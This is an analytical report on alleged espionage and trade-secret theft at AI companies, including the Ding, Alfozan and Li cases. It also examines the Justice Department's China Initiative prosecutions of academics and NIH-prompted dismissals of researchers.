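On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today puts it at $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported in August that the Justice Department had not said whether it would.

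In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds under a 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets. The law covers foreign companies that take part in such a theft or benefit from it, and the department doesn't have to convince a jury that a government was behind the theft.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan's case looks more like the work of a foreign government than Ding's, but much less of it has been proved. Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who worked at Meta and then a start-up before joining OpenAI in 2025. The FBI arrested him in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of bugging a room where OpenAI's executives meet by hiding a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television. They have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, but not with stealing trade secrets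 or acting for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty.

During the argument over bail, prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had messaged Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026, trying to recruit him for a job on a new Saudi AI initiative. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100" in agreement. After the arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund his release. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays these claims from a WIRED report. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse cited concern about the Saudi ties and ordered that Alfozan stay in custody.

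Much of this could be innocent, since Gulf states openly compete for AI engineers and consulates help arrested citizens. Even an insistent job offer from a royal is ordinary recruitment. It would become espionage only if somebody asked Alfozan for OpenAI's secrets or he set out to supply them, and prosecutors have not publicly produced such a request.

By late November the government's position looked weaker. Alfozan's lawyer wrote in a release motion that prosecutors admitted they had "found no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. Prosecutors objected that the lawyer was assuming their investigation was complete. On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half,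 and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse questioned the evidence of espionage, but a bail ruling depends mainly on whether a defendant will flee or endanger anyone, and it doesn't decide guilt.

Prosecutors have since asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, and the court has set a hearing for 3 December. According to Prokerala, prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them. Someone who bugs an executive meeting might be working for a government, a competitor or an investor, or might personally want to know about upcoming layoffs. The recordings may show which explanation is most likely.

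### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

An AI company can lose secrets without a foreign state being involved. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer on its Grok model. xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, copied confidential files from a work laptop and resigned to take a job at OpenAI. It also said Li had admitted taking files when its representatives confronted him. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor. Judges issue such orders to prevent harm while a case proceeds, so this one doesn't show that Li stole anything. OpenAI has denied any interest in other labs' secrets.

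xAI's allegations resemble the part of the Ding case that survived, apart from the destination. In both, an engineer is said to have copied files at work with another venture waiting. If Li's next employer had been in Shanghai, the same allegations would probably have prompted talk of espionage. A civil suit can also become a criminal matter, since prosecutions for trade secret theft are no longer rare, as the lawyer Notter points out in *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2026). A lab that wants to stop this kind of copying needs the same controls whichever company is hiring.

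### Cases where prosecutors proved a link to a state

Outside the AI labs, prosecutors have proved that employees of American companies worked for foreign governments. The nearest comparison is Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee who accepted a luxury watch and large payments from a Saudi official and looked up information about critics of the kingdom. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024, in an opinion reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US* (2026) case file. The Supreme Court later agreed to review part of the case. A second Twitter employee accused in the scheme, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia the day after the company confronted him and has never stood trial.

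The other comparison is the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer at General Electric. In August 2024 the Second Circuit (2024), another federal appeals court, upheld his conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage and rejected his claim that the evidence was insufficient.

The convictions of Abouammo and Ding make it plausible that a state would recruit inside an AI lab. Saudi Arabia bought access to a social media company to get information about dissidents, and a frontier lab's training methods are surely worth more. The convictions also show that the legal requirements are demanding but can be met. A foreign official paid Abouammo, but prosecutors never found a paying official in Ding's case.

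### Reported approaches to staff

A good deal of reporting is weaker evidence than the court cases because nobody has tested it under oath. The fullest account is a December 2026 New York Times investigation, which drew on court files and over 20 interviews with company insiders, security specialists and former investigators. It described foreign spies targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, and named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat.

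The case of the Google engineer whom a woman approached at a gym comes from this investigation. In it, a member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected honey-trap incidents, in which someone uses romance or sex to obtain secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. Prokerala's account gives no starting figure, and a rise from four to eight would mean something very different for the company than a rise from 400 to 800. The incidents are also only suspected, and people report more of them after their employer warns them about strangers at industry events, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did in 2026. The estimate could therefore reflect a real increase in approaches or better reporting.

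The Financial Times reached a similar conclusion in November. Constantin's summary of its article mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data company that works for the US military. It also quotes the head of Strider, who thinks big technology companies are targeted in the same way as countries. Strider sells intelligence about state-backed threats, so its head has a commercial interest in that view. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee much the same in July, but they were also arguing for a larger government effort.

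The most widely publicised allegation concerns Nvidia, which designs the chips most labs depend on. The Times reported an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed. US officials reportedly believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. In November three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" asset, which repeats the press coverage without adding evidence. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Jensen Huang wrote to House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and he was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

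The officials may have secret intelligence that supports their belief. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether this was a successful operation against one of the most important people in the industry or a relationship that looks suspicious because of the woman's nationality and job. Even if the suspicion is right, the case involves access to a chief executive, which vetting junior engineers would not have prevented.

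### What the official counts measure

The most quoted official figures come from a January 2022 speech by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. He said that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new case to counter Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) still cited both figures three years later.

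One case every 12 hours is about 730 a year. But an opened case only means that agents had grounds to investigate. Wray did not say how many cases led to prison sentences and how many were closed without charges. The figures cover every industry, as well as targets unrelated to companies.

Far fewer cases have become public. CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) found 152 publicly reported instances, or roughly seven a year. In cases where the actor and motive were known, 45% of the actors were Chinese military or government employees and 30% were private Chinese citizens. The survey leaves out 50 smuggling cases and more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits that American companies had brought against Chinese entities. The FBI doesn't publish how many of its investigations find something, so it's unclear whether the true number is closer to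 seven a year or to 730.

A different measure is the number of suspicious-contact reports that DCSA collects from cleared contractors and universities. According to Prokerala, that number fell by nearly a third, from about 32,000, between the agency's last two annual reports, while the incidents that DCSA attributed to foreign entities rose by about 7%. Contractors may have sent fewer trivial reports, or DCSA may have changed how it sorts them. In either case, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of spies. Most AI lab employees also work outside the cleared organizations that DCSA surveys.

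Prosecution statistics don't show what share of engineers, Chinese or otherwise, steal secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade secret theft cases had some link to China. These percentages cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, at a time when a special programme directed them to look for cases involving China.

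To calculate a recruitment rate for AI labs, someone would need to know how many people work at them, how many of those a foreign service has approached and how many agreed to help. The number of employees is easy to estimate, and the labs may have partial records of the approaches. Probably nobody in the United States knows how many employees agreed, and the foreign services that do know won't publish the figure.

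### Little spying, or little detection?

One reading of the shortage of convictions is that states do little recruiting inside AI labs because they have easier ways to get what they want. They can query a public model through thousands of fake accounts, break into a network, read published research or offer a researcher a better job. Recruiting an insider is slow, and a failed attempt may expose the officer who made it. On this reading, most insider threats resemble Ding, an ambitious employee who stole for himself and later thought of the government as a source of money.

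The evidence could also mean that spies are there and nobody is catching them. Ding's case supports this reading too, because he was careless and promoted his company on a stage in Beijing, yet he copied files for a year before anyone at Google looked properly. A more disciplined thief who memorised one training method a month would leave almost nothing to find. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find, and the FBI may prefer to watch a suspect, or to bring a lesser charge that doesn't require secret intelligence in court. The government can fail even against a defendant with undisputed state ties. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against the state-owned Pangang Group after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

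The second reading explains more of the known facts, and some undetected spying at the labs seems likely. But a lack of cases is as consistent with ten hidden spies as with none, so someone who already believes in the spies will never find evidence against them. The lack of cases also can't support a claim that the labs are full of spies.

Better evidence could come from the labs. They now monitor their staff much more closely than Google monitored Ding in 2022, and they could go back through old logs as Google eventually did. If several years of these checks found only people leaving for competitors, the case for little spying would be much stronger, while evidence of engineers passing files to a foreign official would settle the question. For now, such findings mostly stay inside the companies or go to the FBI, which can't discuss them.

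Ding's conduct gave him away. He had an undeclared company, he had uploaded files for a year, and his badge was in use in California while he was in Beijing. Google could have checked any employee for all of these things without knowing which government, if any, might benefit.

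## What did the China Initiative prosecute, and why did so many cases fail?

In the most disputed cases of the Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding ties to China, usually on a grant application or a university form. Unlike the case against Ding, which began with copied files, these cases involved no allegation that anyone had stolen a secret. Several of them failed before trial or in court. The programme also covered real thefts, and some of those convictions were strong.

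### How the programme worked

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 in *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*. That day the Justice Department also unsealed charges against UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed one, over memory-chip secrets belonging to the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 after a trial.

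The department set ten goals. It wanted to identify the most important trade secret cases and give them enough investigators. It also planned to act against unregistered agents of Beijing, bribery by Chinese companies that competed with American ones, and threats to the 5G supply chain. Academics fell under a goal about "non-traditional collectors", the people without spy training whom the NCSC still warns about. For that goal, the department promised only to develop an enforcement strategy.

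According to the Department of Justice, John Demers, head of its National Security Division, led the initiative with a senior FBI executive and five US attorneys. US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in the country's 94 judicial districts. One of the five, Alex Tse of northern California, is now a judge and released Alfozan on bail. US attorneys also had a role in the outreach, since one of the programme's goals was to give them intelligence and materials for warning people in their districts.

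FBI field offices did most of the investigating and took the results to local prosecutors. In February 2020, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that all 56 field offices were investigating Chinese technology theft.

### From stolen secrets to grant forms

A disclosure case needs less evidence than a trade secret theft case. One common charge was making a false statement, which means knowingly telling the federal government something untrue that could influence its decision. The other was wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. If a professor left a contract with a university in Wuhan off a form, the contract and the form are most of the documents an investigator needs. Whether the omission is a crime depends on what the form asked, what the professor understood, and whether a full answer could have influenced the government's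 decision.

By late 2021, fraud cases against researchers and professors were the largest group in the China Initiative. In emails that the Department of Justice later released, Bloomberg reporters asked officials to comment on an analysis of 50 cases that prosecutors had brought or unsealed since the initiative began. Of those cases, 38% were against researchers or professors accused of fraud or visa fraud, 20% involved the Economic Espionage Act, and 16% involved hacking. Three cases included charges of actual espionage.

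Marc Raimondi, a former department spokesman, thought this kind of count missed the point. He told another reporter that the initiative had never been limited to economic espionage charges, and compared it to the department's ransomware task force. If prosecutors charged a ransomware gang member with money laundering, he argued, it would still be a ransomware case. That is reasonable when investigators have evidence of the underlying crime, but there may be no theft behind a professor's omission on a form.

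Some of the programme's founders came to agree that it had changed. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney for Massachusetts and another of the original five, wrote in November 2021 that the initiative had "drifted" and in some ways "lost its focus", according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. He still thought the original policy was sound.

### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review published their own database of 77 cases. Guo and Aloe described the work to the podcast host Kaiser Kuo (2021) in *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. They began with the press releases on the department's China Initiative web page and compared them with the court records for each case. They then added cases that officials or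 news reports had linked to the programme but that were missing from the page.

By one count, China Initiative cases had 148 individual defendants, of whom 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted.

Most of the remaining defendants had not been acquitted, so a quarter is not the programme's success rate. Many cases were still open, and a large share of those had stalled because the defendants were abroad. For example, prosecutors indicted Chinese military hackers over the theft of data from the credit company Equifax, but had little expectation that they would ever appear in court. Kuo compared the figure with conviction rates of about 90% for earlier espionage and white-collar cases, but such rates normally leave out defendants who never appear.

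The heritage figure should also be read with care, because a programme about the Chinese government will charge many people in China. Aloe said racial profiling was very hard to prove with numbers because it depends on intent, but she and Guo thought the figures showed a disproportionate effect on people of Chinese descent. The reporters also knew their list was incomplete, and they sometimes had to judge whether a related case belonged on it.

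The department's own figures are smaller. In August 2021 it told The Washington Post that since the launch it had brought or resolved nine economic espionage cases, seven trade secret cases and 12 cases of fraud on universities or grant-making bodies. It reported four convictions for espionage or theft and four for academic fraud. It did not track how many such cases it had closed without charges.

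Two of the four academic convictions were of a married couple who pleaded guilty to spending university and grant money on personal expenses. Prosecutors had later added charges about Chinese funding, but the couple did not plead guilty to those. The Justice Department left the convictions off its China Initiative web page for that reason, but still counted them, with a caveat, among its successes.

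The reporters found that, while they were asking questions, the department had removed 17 cases with 39 defendants from the web page and added two cases with five defendants. Officials told them this was standard practice. The released emails largely support the reporters' suspicion that their questions contributed to the changes. On 9 November 2021, Raimondi told his former colleagues about a call from MIT Technology Review and suggested removing a case about a man who financed the smuggling of 1,500 protected turtles to Hong Kong. Five days later, a press official listed that case for removal, along with several that had ended in dismissal or acquittal. His list included only about half of the 17 removed cases.

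The department had a fair reason for removing dismissed cases from its list. It told the Post that it didn't want to keep publicising allegations after a case was dismissed, and it left the old press releases online with a note about the outcome. But the removals also made the initiative look more successful. Gang Chen, the best-known defendant after Charles Lieber, had never been on the list. In August officials called that an oversight and promised to add him, but in November he still wasn't listed.

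### Gang Chen

In January 2021, FBI agents arrested Chen, a nanotechnologist who had led MIT's mechanical engineering department. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement (Yu, 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*). They mainly alleged that he had left Chinese affiliations off a 2017 application for an Energy Department grant.

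Officials went beyond the charges when they announced them. At a press conference, they questioned Chen's loyalty, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Civil Society China Initiative One Pager* (2024). Prosecutors also pointed to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the money was for a collaboration between the two universities and had not gone to Chen personally.

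A year later prosecutors told the court that, in light of new information, they could no longer prove their case. A judge dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022 (Thomas, 2022). Prosecutors had acknowledged that Chen was under no obligation to disclose the affiliations, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. Ambrose reported that Chen has since argued that prosecutors failed to look for the evidence that cleared him. If he is right, they charged him with lying on a form before establishing what it required. Chen also argued that the Energy Department should have spoken up sooner, Ambrose reported.

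### Franklin Tao

Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas also known as Feng Tao, was among the first academics arrested under the programme, in 2019. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and false statements, accusing him of hiding a position at a Chinese university and membership of a talent programme. ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ’s China Initiative* quotes a civil-rights lawyer who pointed out that the indictment alleged no economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, and that neither affiliation was illegal. Tao's lawyers said the FBI had used an unreliable informant's lies to obtain a search warrant.

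The evidence that Tao had concealed something was much stronger than in Chen's case, and in April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. That September the trial judge threw out the three fraud convictions, according to The Scientist's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*. She reasoned that Tao may have deceived people but had not cheated the agencies out of money, because they had received the research they paid for. In January 2023 she sentenced him to time served.

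The remaining count concerned a conflict-of-interest form that Tao had submitted to his university. In July 2024, after Tao had spent nearly five years as a defendant, the Tenth Circuit appeals court overturned that conviction too. It held that prosecutors had not shown the form could have influenced any funding decision by the two federal agencies involved. The vote was two to one, so this was a closer call than Chen's case.

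### Charles Lieber

The case against Lieber, the Harvard chemist, held up because prosecutors could show that he had answered a direct question falsely and had not declared money he received. He had a contract with a university in Wuhan worth up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In 2018 Defense Department investigators asked him about the Thousand Talents programme, China's best-known scheme for recruiting scientists, and he denied that anyone had asked him to join. After his arrest, he told FBI agents on video that he had received some of his pay in cash and brought it home.

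In December 2021, the jury convicted him on all six counts, which covered false statements, false tax returns and unreported foreign bank accounts. His 2023 sentence was the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and about $34,000 in back taxes.

Defenders of the programme can cite Lieber's case as proof that concealment was sometimes deliberate and that not every defendant was Chinese. But the case is hard to call a counterintelligence success, because prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets, and his light sentence suggests that the judge saw him more as a dishonest professor than as a security threat.

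### The same mistakes before 2018

In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, on charges that could have sent him to prison for decades. They believed he had emailed Chinese colleagues a design he had agreed not to share, for a "pocket heater", a device that makes thin superconducting films. Gorski and Toomey (2021) describe the accusation as wrong. The drawings showed a different device, and several physicists, including one of the pocket heater's inventors, confirmed this after Xi's lawyer consulted them. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, a few months after dropping charges against Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist. Gorski and Toomey are civil-liberties lawyers and represent Xi in a lawsuit against the government, but the dropped charges support their account.

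An engineer could have told the two devices apart in minutes. Apparently nobody on the prosecution side asked one before the arrest.

Prosecutors had also begun to charge many more people of Chinese descent well before the initiative started in 2018, so it can't have caused the rise. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review, sorted people charged under the Economic Espionage Act by name. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. This doesn't prove that investigators were biased, because names are a rough guide to ancestry and thefts for China may have increased in those years.

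### Why the cases failed

Defining the programme by country affected whom agents investigated. Guo's sources told her that the "nexus to China" a case needed had no legal definition. In practice it could include family, property or travel. The department insisted that it applied the same standard of proof as in any other case. That may be true, but if agents mainly check professors with Chinese connections, most of the faulty forms they find will belong to those professors. Nobody did the same search on professors with ties to Germany or Israel, so it is unknown whether their paperwork was any better.

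Five cases that the department dropped in July 2021 illustrate this. Prosecutors had charged most of the researchers with hiding military ties on their visa applications. But China's armed forces run hospitals and universities with civilian staff, and FBI analysts had concluded that such ties were an unreliable sign of deception and an even weaker sign of technology transfer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). In the case of Juan Tang, a cancer researcher, a judge also excluded her statements because agents hadn't told her of her right not to speak to them, Inside Higher Ed reported. Prosecutors lost the use of Ding's statements because of the same kind of error.

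Pressure to produce cases is harder to document. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns against the programme, says Demers wanted cases from all 94 districts. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the Los Angeles Times about pressure to produce indictments. Wray publicly measured the bureau's effort by how often it opened cases, which in 2020 was a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every 10 hours, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. Many of those were probably not criminal cases, since the FBI's count can include pure intelligence work.

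In *Commentary by Carol Lam for the Committee of 100*, Lam (2021), a former US attorney in San Diego, explains how such pressure works without a quota. She recalls that after a campaign against illegal guns succeeded in one Virginia district, the Justice Department imposed it on every US attorney's office. Districts with no serious gun problem took over cases from local prosecutors, and crime there did not fall. Something similar could easily have happened with China. Many districts have no chip designer or jet-engine maker with secrets worth stealing, but nearly all have a university whose grant forms prosecutors can easily obtain.

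Agents also misread the science, which could make a case fail even when they had no quota to fill and no bias. They misunderstood a piece of equipment in Xi's case, and in Chen's they misunderstood how academic collaboration and grant rules worked, including ties that universities had encouraged, as Feng (2024) pointed out. Agents who spend their careers on bank fraud or drug cases can't be expected to know these things, but they can ask the funding agency or an outside scientist before making an arrest.

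The most serious error was to treat an undisclosed tie as a proxy for spying. Spies hide their connections, but so do people who want two salaries, find the disclosure form confusing, or fear that a Chinese name on it will invite questions. Investigators who found no espionage did not necessarily drop the case. Lelling told Guo that he still regarded these prosecutions as successes, even when someone first suspected of passing information to China pleaded guilty to tax fraud or false statements.

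Such a plea may establish little of what the original indictment alleged, as in the case of Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences and dropped 58 when he pleaded guilty to one false statement to the FBI, according to Mondaq's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases*. He had lied about patents in China that bore his name, and he went to prison for it.

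### The convictions for theft

Most of the criticism concerned academics, and many of the other cases caused little controversy, as Ambrose noted when the programme ended. The strongest of these cases was against Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu helped arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China, then pressed for technical details of the company's jet-engine fan blades. The FBI, working with GE, drew him to a meeting in Belgium, where police arrested him. A jury in Ohio convicted him of economic espionage and theft offences in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years.

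In another case, a jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, of stealing formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans to set up a company in China. Some of the academic convictions were serious too. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, was sentenced to 37 months in prison for hiding his Chinese ties while using about $4 million in federal grants.

It is less clear how much credit the initiative deserves for these cases. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, seven months before Sessions' announcement, and FBI agents arrested the General Electric turbine engineer Xiaoqing Zheng that August. The department acknowledged that its list included cases already pending at the launch. The programme may have brought them more staff and attention, but prosecutors evidently didn't need it to start them. You's case is better evidence for the programme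 because prosecutors charged her in February 2019, after the launch.

### Olsen's review

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in late 2021 and soon began a review of the initiative. By then a judge had acquitted Anming Hu, a Tennessee professor, and prosecutors dropped their case against Chen during the review. On 23 February 2022, Olsen ended the initiative, saying in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that it was "not the right approach" (Olsen, 2022).

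Olsen's speech contained no formal finding on whether the programme was biased, though its supporters sometimes say the review cleared it. He described the review's purpose as "forward-looking", to decide whether the framework still served the department. He did say that real national security concerns had driven the department's actions, and he told reporters that he did not believe investigators had targeted professors because of their ethnicity (PBS, *U.S. drops name of Trump’s China Initiative after criticism*). But he conceded that grouping cases under the China label had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

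The changes he made are better evidence of what had gone wrong. From then on, his division would supervise academic cases closely and consider whether the professor had intended to deceive, whether the omission mattered to the agency, and whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. If a case was weak on these points, a civil or administrative penalty might be enough. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old forms would be less likely to face charges. Chen's case would have been weak under these tests, and Tao's probably would have been too. Prosecutors still took Tao to trial less than four weeks after the changes.

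Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Prosecutors kept bringing China-related theft cases, including Ding's. Dechert's *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative’s “Death” May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* found that the department had dropped the name and some of the more technical prosecutions but was still pursuing suspected Chinese espionage and theft.

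### Attempts to revive it

House Republicans have tried several times to revive the initiative. They put it into a spending bill that was before Congress in early 2024. That September, the House passed a separate bill that critics quoted by AIP described as the same programme "in all but name", but the Senate never passed it.

The next attempt to revive the initiative came in 2025, with the spending bill for fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's text directed the National Security Division to reestablish an office for countering Chinese espionage and influence against American businesses, research institutions and academia. Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress, quoted the text in a letter asking their colleagues to remove it, and pointed out that Congress had rejected similar language in each of the previous two years. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*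 (Samson, 2026) reports that the committee approved the package in September by 34 votes to 28, and that the Republican Tom Cole defended the provision as a necessary response to China.

Congress removed the language before final passage in January 2026. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credits the removal to a campaign by more than 1,000 professors, researchers and others. The proposed office would have covered businesses as well as universities, and therefore staff at AI labs.

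## How did government warnings cost researchers their jobs without a conviction?

Prosecutors failed to convict several scientists they charged under the China Initiative, but far more researchers lost their jobs without standing trial. Typically, an official contacted the employer with a concern about a named person, and the employer then ended that person's employment.

### Anming Hu and the University of Tennessee

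Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, worked on nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. In March 2018 an FBI agent, Kujtim Sadiku, googled Hu's name. Sadiku later testified that somebody had tipped him off about a possible spy, but he couldn't remember who, as Reichman recounts in *Trial Reveals Feds Falsely Accused Chinese-born US Professor of Espionage* (2021). Sadiku found press releases in Chinese, translated them with Google's app and read that Hu had once received a short-term award from the Thousand Talents programme. He then opened an economic espionage investigation.

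The investigation could have ended within weeks. Sadiku interviewed Hu that April and believed his denial that he belonged to the programme, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021). But Sadiku also encouraged Hu to attend a conference in China and to meet him before and after the trip. Hu didn't go. An FBI team then followed him for 21 months, including to work and the grocery store, according to The Intercept's *Ridiculous Case* (2021).

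Sadiku also showed university administrators a PowerPoint presentation that described Hu as an operative of the Chinese military. Caixin's *FBI Agent Admits in Court to Falsely Accusing Ex-Professor of Spying* (2021), citing the Knoxville News Sentinel, reports that Hu's lawyer asked Sadiku at the trial whether that statement was false. Sadiku confirmed that he had prepared the slides and testified that "no, Hu wasn't involved in the Chinese military". He had never told the university so. The judge did not mention the slides in his opinion, so this account depends on the newspaper's courtroom reporting. The judge did write that the espionage suspicions proved unfounded and that Sadiku kept updating the university until at least late 2019.

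The university didn't dismiss Hu when it heard the accusation, and it granted him tenure after he applied in 2018. But its administrators cooperated with the agents and hid the investigation from him. They also handed over his files without a warrant, according to a Knox News report that APA Justice's *Anming Hu* quotes. An employer can usually volunteer its own records, but Hu had no chance to explain what was in them.

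Later in 2018 Jean Mercer, a senior research administrator, had to sign a $50,000 agreement with NASA for Hu's work. She had heard about the suspicions by then, so she asked the university's lawyers to check with federal agents whether she should sign, and was told to go ahead. Prosecutors later charged Hu with wire fraud over the email that sent this agreement to NASA, and over a $5,000 invoice under it. They argued that he had tricked the university into giving NASA a false assurance about his Chinese ties. That argument looks weak for this agreement, because Mercer already knew that agents had concerns about him when she signed.

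Agents arrested Hu on 27 February 2020. The university had suspended him two days earlier, according to a timeline from its provost that APA Justice cites. Inside Higher Ed dates the unpaid suspension to March, after the university had confirmed the indictment. In October the university dismissed him because he couldn't renew his work authorisation. The president of the faculty senate pointed out that Hu had lost the authorisation because of the university's own action, and might not be able to regain it without the job.

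Hu's trial in June 2021 ended with a hung jury. Prosecutors wanted to retry him, but Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on all six counts on 9 September. Congress bars NASA from funding collaboration with China, and Hu had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. Varlan found that NASA had received the research it paid for, and that no rational jury could conclude Hu knew the post made him ineligible for NASA funding. The University of Tennessee had told staff in training slides that it did not regard them as "entities of China".

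Hu's paperwork was still poor. On six annual forms between 2013 and 2019, he answered "no" when asked whether he worked for an outside organisation. His Beijing contract offered about $4,700 a month for at least two months a year, or about $9,400 for the minimum two months. Reichman puts Hu's actual earnings below $2,000 a year. The university's policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what staff had to disclose. An employer that knew only about the forms might have reprimanded him and had him redo them.

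Hu got his tenured post back on 1 February 2022. The university's offer included back pay for the unpaid suspension, but nothing for the almost 16 months between his dismissal and his return. It also included $200,000 over three years to restart his research, although WPLN, a Nashville radio station, later reported the sum as $300,000. Hu told the station that he had borrowed heavily from relatives and had not seen his young daughter in over two years. His son, a student at the university, had to leave the country when Hu lost his visa.

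### The letters from the National Institutes of Health

In biomedical research, the warnings usually came through the funder. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. According to *Safeguarding Integrity While Enabling Collaborations* (Lauer and Valdez, 2023), the FBI told NIH in May 2016 that some scientists might be leaking confidential grant applications they had agreed to review. Lauer and Valdez both worked at NIH, and Lauer signed many of the letters that followed. Over the next two years, the FBI helped the agency learn about dozens of scientists with possible links to Chinese talent programmes.

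In July 2018, NIH began writing to universities and hospitals about individual researchers. A letter typically asked about an undeclared foreign job or grant and requested the related documents. NIH couldn't dismiss the scientists, because they worked for the institutions, but it could question an institution's answer. Lauer and Valdez write that some institutions accepted their scientists' denials and changed their minds only after NIH pushed back, usually by citing public information. An employer that had cleared someone then had to defend the decision to its main source of research money.

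The best-known count comes from *Pall of Suspicion*, an article in the journal *Science* in which Mervis (2023) reported that 103 of the 246 scientists named in the letters, or 42%, had lost their jobs. Most of the 246 had tenure, which is supposed to make dismissal difficult.

The figure probably includes people who resigned or retired early under pressure, since NIH counted such departures together with dismissals in an earlier summary, Lauer's *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (2021). It is also not a count of jobs lost to FBI warnings, because law enforcement had referred only 75 of NIH's 214 cases by June 2021. Institutions had reported another 56, and the rest came from tips and staff checks. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Lauer and Valdez, 2022) reports that by August 2022 the most common source was NIH staff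 who noticed mismatches between grant records and publications.

The count also doesn't separate people who had seriously broken the rules from people who had made a mistake. Outsiders can't tell them apart either, because universities treat the investigations as confidential personnel matters. Very few of the cases reached a court. In mid-2021 Lauer counted 79 departures but only two convictions and one civil settlement. Some criminal complaints were still under seal at the time.

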